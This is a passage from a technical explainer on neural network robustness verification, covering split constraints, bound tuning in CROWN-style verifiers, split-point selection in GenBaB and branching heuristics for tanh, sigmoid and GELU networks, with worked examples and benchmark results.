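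Multipliers can also expose subproblems that contain no inputs at all. Suppose that two first-layer neurons receive x₁ + x₂ and 2x₁ + x₂, and that the search has reached a subproblem with x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 and 2x₁ + x₂ ≤ −1.5. Each condition is possible on its own, but together they require x₁ ≤ −1.5, which lies outside the box. Giving both constraints the same multiplier β adds

−β(x₁ + x₂) + β(2x₁ + x₂ + 1.5) = β(x₁ + 1.5)

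to the lower bound. Since x₁ is at least −1, this term is at least β/2, and the bound grows without limit as β increases. Once it passes 0, the verifier discards the subproblem. With too few steps it may miss the contradiction and continue splitting an empty region, which wastes time but does not affect soundness.

Tests on ReLU networks suggest that enforcing the split constraints saves a lot of work. *Fast and Complete* and *Beta-CROWN* both describe verifiers that propagate bounds on a GPU, but only the *Beta-CROWN* verifier enforces these constraints. On the deepest of three networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images, the *Fast and Complete* verifier needed an average of 2,455 branches per property, compared with 205 for *Beta-CROWN* with a standard branching heuristic. On another of these networks, *Fast and Complete* left 17% of the properties unsolved after an hour,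 compared with 6% for *Beta-CROWN*. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the multipliers, because the verifiers also optimize their lines and intervals differently. Shi and colleagues tested GenBaB only with the constraints included, so there is no corresponding measurement for smooth activations.

### Recomputing the other intervals or keeping them

A split can also narrow the intervals of other neurons. The neuron that receives 2x₁ + x₂ has the interval [−3, 3] over the whole square. On the branch x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0, its pre-activation is x₁ plus the nonnegative number x₁ + x₂, so it cannot fall below −1, and the interval shrinks to [−1, 3]. If the neuron uses tanh, the gap between CROWN's lines at 0 shrinks from 0.65 to 0.38.

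Recomputing this interval also requires a multiplier. Without one, the minimum of 2x₁ + x₂ over the square is still −3. Subtracting β(x₁ + x₂) with β = 1 leaves x₁, whose minimum is −1. Neurons in later layers can get tighter bounds even without multipliers, because the bounds on their pre-activations use the better lines for the split neuron.

However, a full recomputation requires up to 1,200 additional bounds per subproblem in a network with 600 hidden neurons, because each neuron's interval has two limits. Passes that begin in early layers are shorter than a pass from h, but together they can take far longer than that single pass. Optimizing the bounds takes more work still, because each limit has its own best multipliers. Wang and colleagues estimate that a ReLU network with L layers of d neurons has on the order of L²d² adjustable numbers if every limit has its own set. They reduce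 this to the order of L²d by sharing the numbers among neurons in the same layer.

Recomputing the intervals can produce tighter bounds than an LP. The bound from the multipliers equals the LP bound only for fixed intervals. If the verifier also improves the intervals, it can use tighter lines than the LP did and so obtain a higher bound on h.

GenBaB nevertheless keeps the original intervals and updates only that of the neuron it has just split. This is sound because limits that hold for all of C also hold for any part of it. Each subproblem needs about as much memory as an ordinary evaluation of the network. A split also leaves the lines of all other activations unchanged unless they share the split value, so estimating the effect of a possible split takes less computation. But loose lines also stay loose. If the neuron that receives 2x₁ + x₂ limits the bound on h, the search may have to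 split it separately to obtain an improvement that recomputation would have provided.

Wang and colleagues support both options in *Beta-CROWN* but compute the intervals only once for the networks they test. They found that recomputing them in every round took too long, and that examining many subproblems quickly was better overall for most models. On one CIFAR-10 network, an older LP-based solver averaged about 1,020 branches and 2,368 seconds per property, while *Beta-CROWN* with a similar branching heuristic averaged about 510,000 branches and 226 seconds. The older solver timed out on 36% of the properties and *Beta-CROWN* on 6%. The hardware and the bounding method also differed, so these results don't isolate the effect of recomputation, but they show that a search can finish sooner despite examining far more subproblems if it processes each one fast enough.

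The number of subproblems is therefore a poor basis for comparing the two options. *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022) observes that this number often approximates the total bounding time well, but that can hold only when the time per subproblem stays roughly constant. If recomputing intervals makes each subproblem take 50 times as long, it must eliminate at least 98% of the subproblems to avoid increasing the total time.

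Recomputation has an additional benefit for ReLU networks. *Learning to Split* (2025) describes solvers that tighten the pre-activation intervals in each subproblem to find ReLUs whose inputs can no longer change sign. The search never has to split these ReLUs. The case for recomputation is weaker in sigmoid, tanh and GELU networks because their neurons never become exactly linear, although Shi and colleagues do not report a direct comparison.

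A verifier can also spend more time computing the intervals before the search begins. For several small, fully connected ReLU networks, Wang and colleagues used 80% of the time budget to compute some of the intervals with a mixed-integer solver, then kept those intervals throughout the search. They found that the tighter intervals helped for these networks. Every later subproblem uses the same intervals, so each one benefits from the solver's work.

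## Adjusting the bounding lines compared with splitting the interval

When the initial bounding lines do not prove a property, a verifier can look for better lines while keeping every pre-activation interval the same. This creates no new subproblems, so verifiers usually try it before splitting. But even with the best lines, a verifier cannot prove some true properties without splitting intervals.

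### Tangent points as adjustable numbers

*Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018) introduced CROWN, which picks its bounding lines by fixed rules. Lyu, Ko and colleagues (2019) treat the lines as variables in *Fastened CROWN*, but only the slopes need a search. They prove that if the slopes stay fixed, lowering an upper line or raising a lower one never worsens the output bound, so each line should touch the curve. A line tangent at a point d has slope S′(d) and height S(d) − d·S′(d) at z = 0, so d is the only number to choose.

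The allowed values of d are the points where the envelope is curved. A tangent to the concave envelope lies on or above the envelope, which lies on or above the activation, so every allowed d gives a valid upper line. Similarly, tangents to the convex envelope give valid lower lines. If the envelope is a single chord, the verifier uses that chord and has nothing to tune.

For tanh on [−2, 2], the upper line may touch the curve anywhere from 0.770 to 2, and the lower line anywhere from −2 to −0.770. CROWN's fixed rule makes the upper line touch at 0.770 and DeepPoly's makes it touch at 2, so the two methods use opposite ends of the range.

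Shi and colleagues extend the idea to GELU. On an interval that crosses 0, the upper line is always the chord, and the lower line can touch GELU anywhere between the two tangent points of the convex envelope. On [−3, 3], the lower line's slope can range from −0.077 to 1.077. This closely resembles ReLU, where any line through the origin with a slope from 0 to 1 is a valid lower bound.

The verifier tunes the tangent points by gradient ascent, as it does the split multipliers, and moves any d that leaves its range back to the nearest endpoint. Lyu and colleagues show that the search over lines, unlike the search for multipliers, is generally nonconvex in networks with more than two layers, so gradient ascent can stop at a local maximum and miss the best lines.

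*Fast and Complete* applied gradient-based tuning inside branch-and-bound and reported speedups of up to five times over the best verifiers of the time. The tuning method is now called α-CROWN.

### The best line depends on the output

The table gives lower bounds on three expressions. The variable x ranges over [−2, 2], and x₁ and x₂ range over [−1, 1], so every tanh input lies in [−2, 2]. Upper lines touch tanh at d and lower lines at −d.

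| Expression | d = 0.770 (CROWN) | d = 1 | d = 2 (DeepPoly) | True minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tanh(x) | −1.362 | −1.182 | −0.964 | −0.964 |
| tanh(x₁ + x₂) − tanh(x₁ − x₂) | −1.561 | −1.523 | −1.787 | −1.523 |
| tanh(x) − tanh(x) | −0.398 | −0.683 | −1.645 | 0 |

DeepPoly's lines have the largest area between them of the three pairs, but they give the exact minimum of a single tanh because the lower line touches the curve at x = −2, where the minimum occurs. For tanh(x₁ + x₂) − tanh(x₁ − x₂), the minimum occurs at pre-activations −1 and 1, so tangents at those points give the exact minimum. In the earlier example, which adds 1.6 to this difference, moving the tangent points from 0.770 to 1 raises the lower bound from 0.039 to the true minimum of 0.077, but it also increases the area between the two lines from 1.59 to 2.73.

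Gradient ascent finds these tangent points without knowing where the minimum lies. If both move together, the bound on the difference is

−2[tanh(d) + tanh′(d)(1 − d)],

and its derivative with respect to d is 4 tanh(d) tanh′(d)(1 − d). The derivative is positive below d = 1 and negative above it.

A line that is tighter at every point of the interval can still make the output bound worse. Lyu and colleagues observed this in practice and proved that it cannot happen if the verifier uses the same lines for every bound it computes. It can happen otherwise because the backward pass uses the lines but ignores the intervals on which they are valid. If the verifier computes an interval with one set of lines and then switches to another, a pre-activation in the relaxed network may fall outside that interval, where a line that is tighter inside the interval can be looser.

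Lyu and colleagues nevertheless let each bound have its own lines, and the table gives a reason to do so. A neuron in the next layer that receives only tanh(x) gets its best lower limit with d = 2, while a neuron that receives tanh(x₁ + x₂) − tanh(x₁ − x₂) needs d = 1. If both neurons shared one set of lines, at least one interval would be looser.

The certified radius is the largest ε for which the verifier can prove robustness. On a sigmoid network with 12 layers of 20 neurons, trained to diagnose faults in electric drives, tuning raised the average certified radius from 0.078 to 0.151. An LP with up to three fixed lines on each side of the curve reached 0.108 and took 153 seconds per image, compared with 9 seconds for tuning. Sigmoid networks benefited more than ReLU networks. On CIFAR-10 networks with eight layers of 2,048 neurons, tuning increased the radius by 38% with sigmoid and 9%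 with ReLU.

### Two neurons that cancel

The last row of the table is different from the others, because none of its bounds comes near the true minimum. Add a constant m to get

h = tanh(x) − tanh(x) + m, with x in [−2, 2].

The network computes the two tanh values in separate neurons, with output weights 1 and −1. The weighted values always cancel, so h equals m everywhere and is positive for any positive m. CROWN's lines give a lower bound of m − 0.398 on h.

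No other lines give a better bound. At x = 0 the convex and concave envelopes of tanh are −0.199 and 0.199, so no valid lower line can be above −0.199 there and no valid upper line can be below 0.199. Every choice of lines therefore allows the first neuron to output −0.199 and the second to output 0.199 at the same input, which gives h = m − 0.398. Adding more lines does not help, because even the exact envelopes allow this combination. If m is 0.3, the property holds, but adjusting the lines on the unsplit interval cannot prove it.

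The same construction with GELU on [−3, 3] gives a much looser bound. The gap between GELU's envelopes reaches 1.496, so the best bound is m − 1.496.

Splitting removes part of the loss. Splitting both neurons at 0 and tuning the lines again raises the bound to m − 0.283 for tanh and to m − 0.169 for GELU, and further splits keep raising it. If the search splits only the first tanh neuron and the verifier doesn't recompute the second neuron's interval, that interval remains [−2, 2] on the branch x ≤ 0 and the bound stays at m − 0.398.

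### The barrier for single-neuron relaxations

Exact duplicates are rare in trained networks, but neurons in a layer share inputs, and a relaxation that treats each activation separately loses some of the dependence between them. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) study the best bound such relaxations can give in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*. For given pre-activation intervals, they obtain this bound by constraining every activation to lie between its convex and concave envelopes. They also prove that, for a class of activations that includes sigmoid and tanh, a Lagrangian dual of the original nonconvex problem gives exactly the same bound, so verifiers based on that dual cannot improve on it.

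Salman and colleagues measured the effect only on ReLU networks, using more than 22 CPU-years. On a normally trained MNIST network with ε = 0.02, the best single-neuron relaxation left 26.4% of test images without a proof of robustness. A mixed-integer solver with a one-hour limit left 13.5%, so at least 12.9% of the images were robust but could not be proved so by the relaxation. The difference was much smaller on a network trained with bounds from such a relaxation. With ε = 0.1, the relaxation left 17.2% of the images without a proof, and the exact figure was 14.5%.

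One way past the barrier is to relax a neuron as a function of all its inputs, as Carrasco and Muñoz do when they derive envelopes of S(w·x + b). *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) takes this approach for ReLU and reports a fast propagation method that outperforms the strongest possible method subject to the barrier. This approach would not tighten the relaxation of the two cancelling neurons, because each has only one input, so its envelope over the input is the same as its envelope over the pre-activation.

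### Better intervals and constraints on groups of neurons

The bound that Salman and colleagues study depends on the pre-activation intervals, which tuning can also improve. According to *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (2021), the α,β-CROWN verifier tunes the intermediate intervals and the final bound together. This can let it outperform a typical LP verifier, so its developers do not use an LP solver to tighten bounds.

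For example, suppose a tanh neuron in the second layer receives tanh(x₁ + x₂) − tanh(x₁ − x₂). Tuning the first-layer lines shrinks its interval from [−1.561, 1.561] to [−1.523, 1.523], which reduces the gap between its own lines at 0 from 0.269 to 0.258. The gain is small for one neuron, but it carries over to later layers. Better intervals raise the barrier but do not remove it. The intervals of the cancelling neurons are already exact, so joint tuning leaves their bound at m − 0.398.

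To do better without splitting, the verifier needs constraints that link several neurons. Müller, Makarchuk and colleagues (2021), in *PRIMA*, compute such constraints for sigmoid and tanh as well as ReLU. PRIMA works on overlapping groups of typically three to five neurons in the same layer:

- It bounds each pre-activation in the group and every sum or difference of two or more of them. A group of three neurons gets 26 of these constraints.
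- It divides the resulting region into pieces on which each activation has tight linear bounds.
- It computes a convex set that contains all the pieces, adding the neurons' outputs one at a time to keep the geometry manageable.
- It passes the constraints that describe this set to an LP, along with those from the other groups.

Computing the smallest such convex set takes exponential time in general, so PRIMA computes a slightly larger one in polynomial time.

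For the cancelling pair, the bounds on the difference of the pre-activations imply that z₁ = z₂. Suppose the method divides the region at 0 and bounds tanh on each side by the chord and the tangent parallel to it. The outputs then satisfy v₁ − v₂ ≥ −0.283 on both sides, and therefore on any combination of the two. The search gets the same bound by splitting both neurons at 0, but this method needs only one LP. The smallest convex set for the pair would satisfy v₁ = v₂ and give the exact bound, m.

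Müller and colleagues report that PRIMA verified up to 30% more images than earlier methods on sigmoid networks and up to 34% more on tanh networks. But Shi and colleagues found that tuning the lines alone verified more images than PRIMA on all eight MNIST networks they took from that study. The largest difference was on a convolutional tanh network, where tuned lines verified 69 of 100 images and PRIMA verified 30. A method subject to the single-neuron barrier can therefore still outperform one that is not. PRIMA takes its initial intervals from a fast incomplete verifier, and looseness in those intervals may lose more precision than the group constraints recover.

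### What splitting added on CIFAR-10

Shi and colleagues also tested how much splitting can verify once the lines are tuned. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 with adversarial examples, allowing each pixel value to change by at most 1/255, and verified robustness to changes of the same size. They used the first 100 images that CROWN could not verify with its fixed lines and for which an attack found no counterexample. The time limit was 300 seconds per image. In the table, 4×100 means four layers with 100 neurons in each hidden layer.

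| Network | Verified with tuned lines | Verified with tuned lines and splitting |
|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid 4×100 | 28 | 58 |
| Sigmoid 4×500 | 16 | 24 |
| Sigmoid 6×100 | 43 | 64 |
| Sigmoid 6×200 | 39 | 50 |
| Tanh 4×100 | 25 | 49 |
| Tanh 6×100 | 6 | 10 |
| GELU 4×100 | 44 | 82 |
| GELU 4×200 | 33 | 65 |
| GELU 4×500 | 27 | 39 |

Over all nine networks, splitting raised the number of proofs from 261 to 441 out of 900. GenBaB starts from the same tuned bounds, so the additional proofs come from the search, although their number depends on how GenBaB chooses its splits. Splitting proved 68% of the images that tuning had left unproved on the smallest GELU network, but only 4% on the deeper tanh network. PRIMA, which supports sigmoid and tanh but not GELU, proved no images on the six networks where it could run.

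The filtering makes these percentages hard to apply to ordinary test images. It removed every image that CROWN can verify with fixed lines, so CROWN with fixed lines scores 0 by construction, and the gain from splitting looks larger than it would over a whole test set. It also removed images with known counterexamples, which no sound method could verify, and this further increases the gain as a percentage. On the eight MNIST networks, Shi and colleagues used the first 100 test images without this filter, and splitting added between 0 and 9 proofs per network. The networks and perturbation sizes also differed, so the filter explains only part of the smaller gain.

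The filter does suit the narrower question of what to do with an image that a quick method fails to prove. But some of the 459 unproved cases may not be robust, because an attack can miss a counterexample that exists. A score below 100 therefore does not mean that the verifier missed a provable image.

Tuning the lines proves the easier images quickly and then stops improving, so it gains nothing from the rest of the 300 seconds. GenBaB proves those images just as fast and uses the remaining time on the others. The experiment therefore measures what splitting achieves in the time that tuning would leave unused, but provides little evidence about which method works better in the first few seconds.

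### When tuning is the better use of time

A tuning step adjusts the lines of all neurons at once, whereas a split improves the lines of one neuron and creates two subproblems. If a proof requires splits on ten particular neurons in every branch, the search must solve 1,024 subproblems. Tuning therefore works better when many neurons each add a little to the error, and splitting works better when a few neurons cause most of it. Once tuning steps stop raising the bound, more of them are unlikely to help, and the verifier should split.

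The results by network size fit this account. With four-layer sigmoid networks, splitting added 30 proofs at a width of 100 but only 8 at a width of 500. For GELU, the gain fell from 38 to 12. Splitting added nothing on two MNIST networks. Shi and colleagues suggest a related reason, that the bounds on the unproved images were too loose before the search began.

The evidence is mixed on whether splitting helps less at larger perturbations, which widen every interval. On the GELU 4×100 network, splitting raised the number of proofs from 39 to 65 at ε = 2/255 but only from 34 to 35 at 8/255. On the sigmoid network of the same size, it raised the number from 16 to 37 at 8/255. Splitting can also help substantially on deeper networks. On a residual GELU network with six convolutional and fully connected layers, it raised the number of proofs from 24 to 74 at 2/255.

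Tuning the lines still helps after a split because the best lines change with the interval. In the cancelling example, with both neurons split at 0, a tangent at the midpoint of each half gives a bound of m − 0.342. Moving the tangent point from 1 to 0.907 on the right half, and from −1 to −0.907 on the left, raises the bound to m − 0.283 without another split.

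## Where to cut a pre-activation interval

The point at which a verifier cuts a smooth activation's pre-activation interval affects how loose the relaxation is on each side, and therefore how many more splits a proof needs.

For tanh on [−2, 2], the area between the convex and concave envelopes is 1.23. After a cut at 0, the right half is concave, so the envelopes there are the curve and its chord. The area between them is

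ln(cosh 2) − tanh 2 = 1.325 − 0.964 = 0.361.

The left half has the same area by symmetry, so the total falls from 1.23 to 0.72. Any cut between −0.77 and 0.77 gives nearly the same total, between 0.715 and 0.722.

The position of the cut matters more when the bounds are straight lines, as in linear bound propagation. With the best lines on each side, a cut at 0 lowers the area from 1.59 to 1.12, while a cut at 0.77 lowers it to 1.17. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Adaptive Refinement and Adversarial Search* (Henriksen and Lomuscio, 2020) derives the smallest-area lines for S-shaped functions. These lines touch the envelopes at the interval's midpoint, and all areas from here on are between such lines.

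### Five rules compared

The table gives the total area left after one cut, with the split point in brackets. "Largest gap" means the point where the two envelopes are farthest apart. The definition uses the envelopes because the gap between two non-parallel straight lines is always largest at an end of the interval.

| Rule | tanh on [−2, 2] | tanh on [−1, 5] | GELU on [−3, 3] | GELU on [−1, 4] |
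|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cut | 1.59 | 5.07 | 8.98 | 2.77 |
| Midpoint | 1.12 (0) | 1.16 (2) | 0.71 (0) | 1.28 (1.5) |
| Inflection point | 1.12 (0) | 2.51 (0) | 3.66 (±1.41) | 1.21 (1.41) |
| Largest gap | 1.12 to 1.17 (−0.77 to 0.77) | 0.61 (1.22) | 0.71 (0) | 0.49 (0.44) |
| Middle of the output range | 1.12 (0) | 2.20 (0.12) | 3.98 (1.51) | 1.67 (1.96) |
| Smallest total area | 1.12 (0) | 0.61 (1.23) | 0.71 (0) | 0.42 (0.2) |

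**Cutting at the midpoint** needs no calculation and works for any function. Each cut halves the width, so repeated cuts shrink an interval at a known rate. The rule does badly when most of the interval lies in a flat tail. On [−1, 11] it cuts tanh at 5, where the curve is already flat. The area falls from 10.57 to 5.07, and nearly all of the remaining area is on [−1, 5]. A cut at 1.5 would leave 0.98. The sigmoid has the same areas on intervals twice as wide, so on [−2, 22] the midpoint cut at 10 leaves 5.07 and a cut at 3 leaves 0.98.

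**Inflection point.** Cutting an S-shaped function at 0 leaves one convex side and one concave side, so the verifier has no tangent equation to solve. But the bounds on a concave piece can still be very loose. On [0, 5], the chord of tanh is up to 0.61 below the curve, which is why this rule has the worst result in the table for tanh on [−1, 5]. The rule also gives no cut point for an interval that doesn't contain 0.

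Lin and Hong (2026), in *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement*, cut at 0 in plain recurrent networks. They split only neurons whose interval crosses 0, so they never split a tanh neuron with the interval [0.5, 5], even though its area of 1.17 is larger than the area that remains on [−2, 2] after a cut at 0. For LSTMs, they instead choose the split point with the smallest total area, because the best cut depends on where the interval lies. They do not test the two rules on the same network.

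Separating convex from concave regions is a poor goal in itself. GELU has two inflection points, so one cut cannot separate its three regions of curvature. On [−3, 3], cutting at either inflection point leaves a total area of 3.66, and cutting at both still leaves 1.77 because almost all of GELU's bend is in the middle piece. Cutting at 0 leaves only 0.71, even though each half still contains an inflection point.

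**Cutting where the gap between the envelopes is largest** comes close to the best possible cut in three of the four columns. But the gap can be largest at more than one point, and those points are not always equally good cuts. For tanh on [−5, 5], the gap is largest everywhere from −1.22 to 1.22. A cut at 0 leaves a total area of 4.87 between the linear bounds, while a cut at 1.22 leaves 5.73.

An interval can be cut where the activation reaches the middle of its output range. If the activation is increasing, each side then gets half of that range. This suits interval arithmetic, which uses only the range, but it works poorly with linear bounds when the curve rises early and then stays flat. On [−1, 5], tanh reaches the middle of its range at 0.12, so the right-hand piece still contains nearly all of the bend towards the flat part. GELU is not monotone, so this rule may not give a unique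 cut. On [−3, 0], GELU takes the middle value of its range at two points.

**The smallest-total-area rule** picks the cut that leaves the least total area in the relaxation. This requires a search over possible cuts, and area is only a proxy for the goal, a higher bound on h. Lin and Hong point out that their version can never loosen the relaxation, since it allows a cut at an endpoint, which is the same as not cutting. This guarantee is weak because the old lines stay valid on both sides of any cut, so no cut can increase the smallest possible area.

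### GenBaB's lookup table

Shi and colleagues use the smallest-area rule in GenBaB. For an interval [l, u] and a split point p, their loss is

loss(p) = ∫ from l to p of (U₁(z) − L₁(z)) dz + ∫ from p to u of (U₂(z) − L₂(z)) dz,

where U₁ and L₁ are the upper and lower lines on [l, p], and U₂ and L₂ are those on [p, u]. All four lines change with p. For sine on [−2, 3], Shi and colleagues show that the smallest loss is at 1.52, close to the crest of the wave, while the midpoint is 0.5.

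Searching for p at every split would slow the verifier down, so GenBaB does the work in advance:

- It lists the intervals whose endpoints lie on a grid from −5 to 5 with a step of 0.01, about 500,000 in all.
- For each interval, it tries possible split points at the same step size and stores the one with the smallest loss.
- During verification, it finds the stored interval closest to the neuron's actual interval and uses its split point.
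- If this gives no valid point, it tries the midpoint.

For intervals inside the grid's range, rounding moves each endpoint by at most 0.005. Outside that range, the closest stored interval is a rougher match, but its split point can still be useful. For [−1, 11], the closest stored interval is [−1, 5], whose best split point for tanh is about 1.23. Cutting [−1, 11] there leaves an area of 1.10, compared with 0.98 for the best cut and 5.07 for the midpoint. The interval [6, 10] has to be cut at its midpoint, because every stored split point is below 5.

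Building the table took 49 seconds for sigmoid, 55 for tanh, 82 for GELU and 112 for sine, and a table for a one-input function occupies 4 MB. Tables for operations with two inputs, such as multiplication, need a coarser step of 0.1 and still occupy 800 MB. Building the tables for LSTMs and Vision Transformers, which contain such operations, took about 750 seconds. If one value feeds several nonlinear operations, GenBaB adds their losses and chooses a single split point for all of them.

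Shi and colleagues call the time to build the table negligible because they build it once per model and reuse it for any number of properties. This is fair for a benchmark of 100 images with a limit of 300 seconds each. But for someone checking one property of one GELU network, 82 seconds is more than a quarter of that limit. In a plain feedforward network, though, the loss depends only on the activation and the interval, so networks with the same activation could share a table.

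### What better split points gained

Shi and colleagues ran GenBaB twice with the same branching heuristic, first with midpoint cuts and then with cuts from the table. They used the nine CIFAR-10 networks from their comparison of tuning with splitting, plus three with sine activations.

| Activation | Networks | Verified with midpoint cuts | Verified with the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 4 | 193 of 400 | 196 of 400 |
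| Tanh | 2 | 58 of 200 | 59 of 200 |
| Sine | 3 | 111 of 300 | 117 of 300 |
| GELU | 3 | 169 of 300 | 186 of 300 |

The table did not reduce the number of proofs for any network, and most of the gain came from GELU. The GELU networks gained 8, 6 and 3 proofs at widths of 100, 200 and 500, with the 4×100 network rising from 74 to 82. No sigmoid or tanh network gained more than one proof. The 4×100 sigmoid network, for example, rose from 57 to 58, and a difference that small could come from a proof finishing just before or just after the time limit.

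Shi and colleagues do not explain why the activations differ, but the shapes of the curves may be the reason. On the interval [−1, 4], cutting at the midpoint, 1.5, leaves an area of 0.155 for the sigmoid, compared with 0.153 for the best cut. The corresponding areas are 0.63 and 0.51 for tanh, and 1.28 and 0.42 for GELU, so for GELU the midpoint leaves about three times as much area as the best cut.

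The sigmoid bends gently over a wide range, so many cuts divide its curvature about equally well. Tanh bends more sharply than the sigmoid, and midpoint cuts can be poor when much of an interval lies in its tail. GELU, like ReLU, bends sharply near 0, and a cut that misses the bend leaves most of the error in one of the two subintervals.

On an interval centred on 0, the midpoint is the best split point for GELU too, so the table can help only when intervals are lopsided. Shi and colleagues do not report how lopsided the intervals in their networks were. If the tanh intervals were mostly short or nearly symmetric, that would explain the small gain for tanh.

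### Is area the right target?

The loss gives equal weight to the space above and below the curve, but the bound on h uses only one of a neuron's two lines, depending on the sign of the neuron's coefficient. The unused line does not tighten the other neurons' intervals either, because GenBaB keeps those intervals unchanged after a split.

For tanh on [−5, 5], cutting at 0 minimizes the total area between the curve and its bounding lines, leaving 2.43 below the curve and 2.43 above it. If only the lower line matters, a cut at 0.6 does better, reducing the area below the curve to 2.08, although the total rises from 4.87 to 5.15. The better cut is on the concave side because the lower line there is a chord, and a shorter chord is closer to the curve. If only the upper line matters, the better cut is at −0.6.

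A verifier could store separate tables for positive and negative coefficients with little overhead, but Shi and colleagues do not report trying this. In the last hidden layer, the output weights fix the signs. Minimizing both sides is a reasonable precaution in earlier layers, where a coefficient can change sign as the verifier tunes lines and multipliers, so a split point chosen for one sign may be wrong.

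One-sided area still does not account for where on the curve the bound needs to be tight. For h = tanh(x) with x in [−2, 2], tuned lines already give the exact minimum, so a cut at 0 cannot improve the bound, even though it removes about 30% of the area between the smallest-area lines. Shi and colleagues tune their lines for each property but choose the split points in advance, based on area.

The loss also sums the two sides, whereas a proof has to succeed on both. On GELU's interval [−1, 4], the best cut leaves a loss of 0.14 on the left and 0.28 on the right, and the search may have to return to the right side long after it has discarded the left. A verifier could instead compute the output bound for several possible cuts and keep the best, but it would have to compute those extra bounds at every split. The area table avoids that computation, and the experiments suggest that it rarely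 does worse than the midpoint.

### Cutting into more than two pieces

GenBaB always splits an interval into two pieces, but three can give much tighter bounds. Cutting tanh on [−2, 2] at −0.85 and 0.85 leaves a total area of 0.27 between the linear bounds, compared with 1.12 after a single cut at 0. Tanh is nearly straight around its inflection point, so the bounds on the middle piece are tight, and the two cuts fall where the curve bends.

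Two successive binary cuts could produce the same three pieces, but the smallest-area rule does not produce them because it chooses each cut to minimize the total area immediately after that cut. It cuts at 0 first, and the best cut of one half then leaves a total of 0.68. Cutting the other half as well gives four pieces with a total of 0.24, only slightly below what three could achieve. For GELU on [−3, 3], the gain from a third piece is smaller. The best pair of cuts, near −0.45 and 0.45, leaves 0.28, compared with 0.71 after one cut at 0.

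Three-way cuts create more subproblems. Cutting the intervals of ten neurons into three pieces each gives 59,049 combinations, compared with 1,024 for two pieces each. Binary cuts also let the verifier choose the next split after seeing the result of the last one. If one half is easy to prove, the verifier can discard it and split a different neuron in the other half.

*BernBRS* (Albool and Shoukry, 2026) limits this growth by nesting three-way cuts. It cuts each selected neuron's interval into a narrow central piece, chosen from the mean and standard deviation of sampled values, and a tail on either side. It cuts the next neuron only inside the central piece of the previous one. Each neuron therefore adds two tails, and p neurons give at most 2p + 1 pieces (21 for ten neurons) instead of 3^p.

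The saving has a drawback, because some of the selected neurons remain uncut in the pieces that contain a tail. Albool and Shoukry also solve a different problem, which is to approximate the set of inputs that lead to a chosen output in networks with polynomial activations. They process the largest regions first. Cutting off small tails suits that purpose, because what remains unresolved there takes up little volume. A robustness proof must cover even small tails, since a counterexample there disproves robustness as much as one in the centre.

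## Which neuron to split next

A verifier must choose which neuron to split before it can look up a split point, and the choice of neuron can matter more. On nine CIFAR-10 networks, Shi and colleagues gained 83 proofs by switching to a better branching heuristic and another 21 by replacing midpoint splits with split points from their lookup table.

### The ideal choice and its cost

Because a proof has to succeed on both branches of a split, the ideal choice is the neuron for which

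min(bound on the left branch, bound on the right branch)

is highest. Bunel and colleagues use this rule to choose which network input to split, and mention the maximum or the product of the two bounds as alternatives.

Applying the rule exactly means computing both bounds for every neuron. A 4×100 network has 300 hidden neurons, so each decision would take 600 bound computations, and the search would use only two of the results. If bounding takes up nearly all the running time, a 300-second search would make about as many splits as a one-second search that computed only the two bounds it needed. Verifiers therefore estimate the effect of each split with a score that is faster to compute.

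### A wide gap with a small weight

The simplest score is the relaxation gap, but it ignores how much the neuron affects the output. Let

h = 1.4 − tanh(x₁) − 0.1·tanh(x₂), with x₁ in [−2, 2] and x₂ in [−5, 5].

The true minimum of h is 0.336. With CROWN's fixed lines, the lower bound is −0.158, which is too low to prove the property. Tuned lines would prove it without a split because the two neurons have separate inputs, but fixed lines keep the arithmetic short. The table shows the effect of one cut at 0.

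| Neuron split | Gap between its lines at 0 | Output weight | Bound on h, left branch | Bound on h, right branch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tanh(x₁) | 0.398 | −1 | 1.204 | 0.023 |
| tanh(x₂) | 0.958 | −0.1 | 0.038 | −0.068 |

The second neuron has more than twice the gap of the first, but splitting it leaves the right branch unproved, while splitting the first neuron proves the property on both branches. Multiplying each gap by the size of the neuron's output weight ranks them correctly, giving 0.398 for the first and 0.096 for the second.

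### VeriNet's impact score

VeriNet, Henriksen and Lomuscio's verifier for ReLU, sigmoid and tanh networks, extends this weighting to every layer. It describes each neuron's pre-activation by a linear expression in the network's inputs, computed as if every earlier activation followed its lower line. It also stores an error for each earlier neuron, the most the expression could change if that neuron followed its upper line instead. Each error starts as the largest gap between the neuron's two lines, and the weights and line slopes of later layers then rescale it.

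At the output, every hidden neuron has an error for each class. Let E_c be its error for the correct class, E_t its error for a rival class t, and T the set of rivals that the current bounds have not ruled out. The neuron's impact score is

|T|·|min(E_c, 0)| + Σ max(E_t, 0), summed over t in T.

A negative E_c lowers the bound on the correct class, while a positive E_t raises the bound on a rival. The factor |T| is there because a better bound on the correct class helps against every remaining rival. If we treat h in the example as the score of the correct class and give a single rival the score 0, the neurons' impact scores are 0.398 and 0.096, so VeriNet would split the first neuron.

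The score misses some useful splits because it starts from the lower lines. If both minus signs in the example are changed to plus signs, the bounds and the benefits of splitting stay the same, since tanh is an odd function. But both errors become positive, which makes both impact scores 0. The lower bound on h then depends on the neurons' lower lines, and the score does not measure how loose those are.

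VeriNet splits the neuron with the highest score. It splits a ReLU at 0, and a sigmoid or tanh at the input where the activation reaches the middle of its output range. It then recomputes the bounds for all later layers, whereas GenBaB keeps the old intervals.

GenBaB handles split constraints with Lagrange multipliers, while VeriNet passes them to an LP solver. VeriNet's bounds on the outputs are linear in the inputs, so the LP needs no variables for hidden neurons. For the branch z ≥ p, the LP requires the neuron's linear upper bound on z to be at least p. Every input in the branch satisfies this condition, but some inputs outside it may too.

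For each rival class, the solver then looks for an input at which the bounds allow the network to choose that class. If no such input exists, VeriNet drops the class from this branch and all its descendants. Otherwise, it runs the real network on the input the solver found and, if that input is not a counterexample, starts a gradient search from it. On fully connected ReLU networks trained on MNIST, VeriNet found every known counterexample in less than a second and had to split for only one of them.

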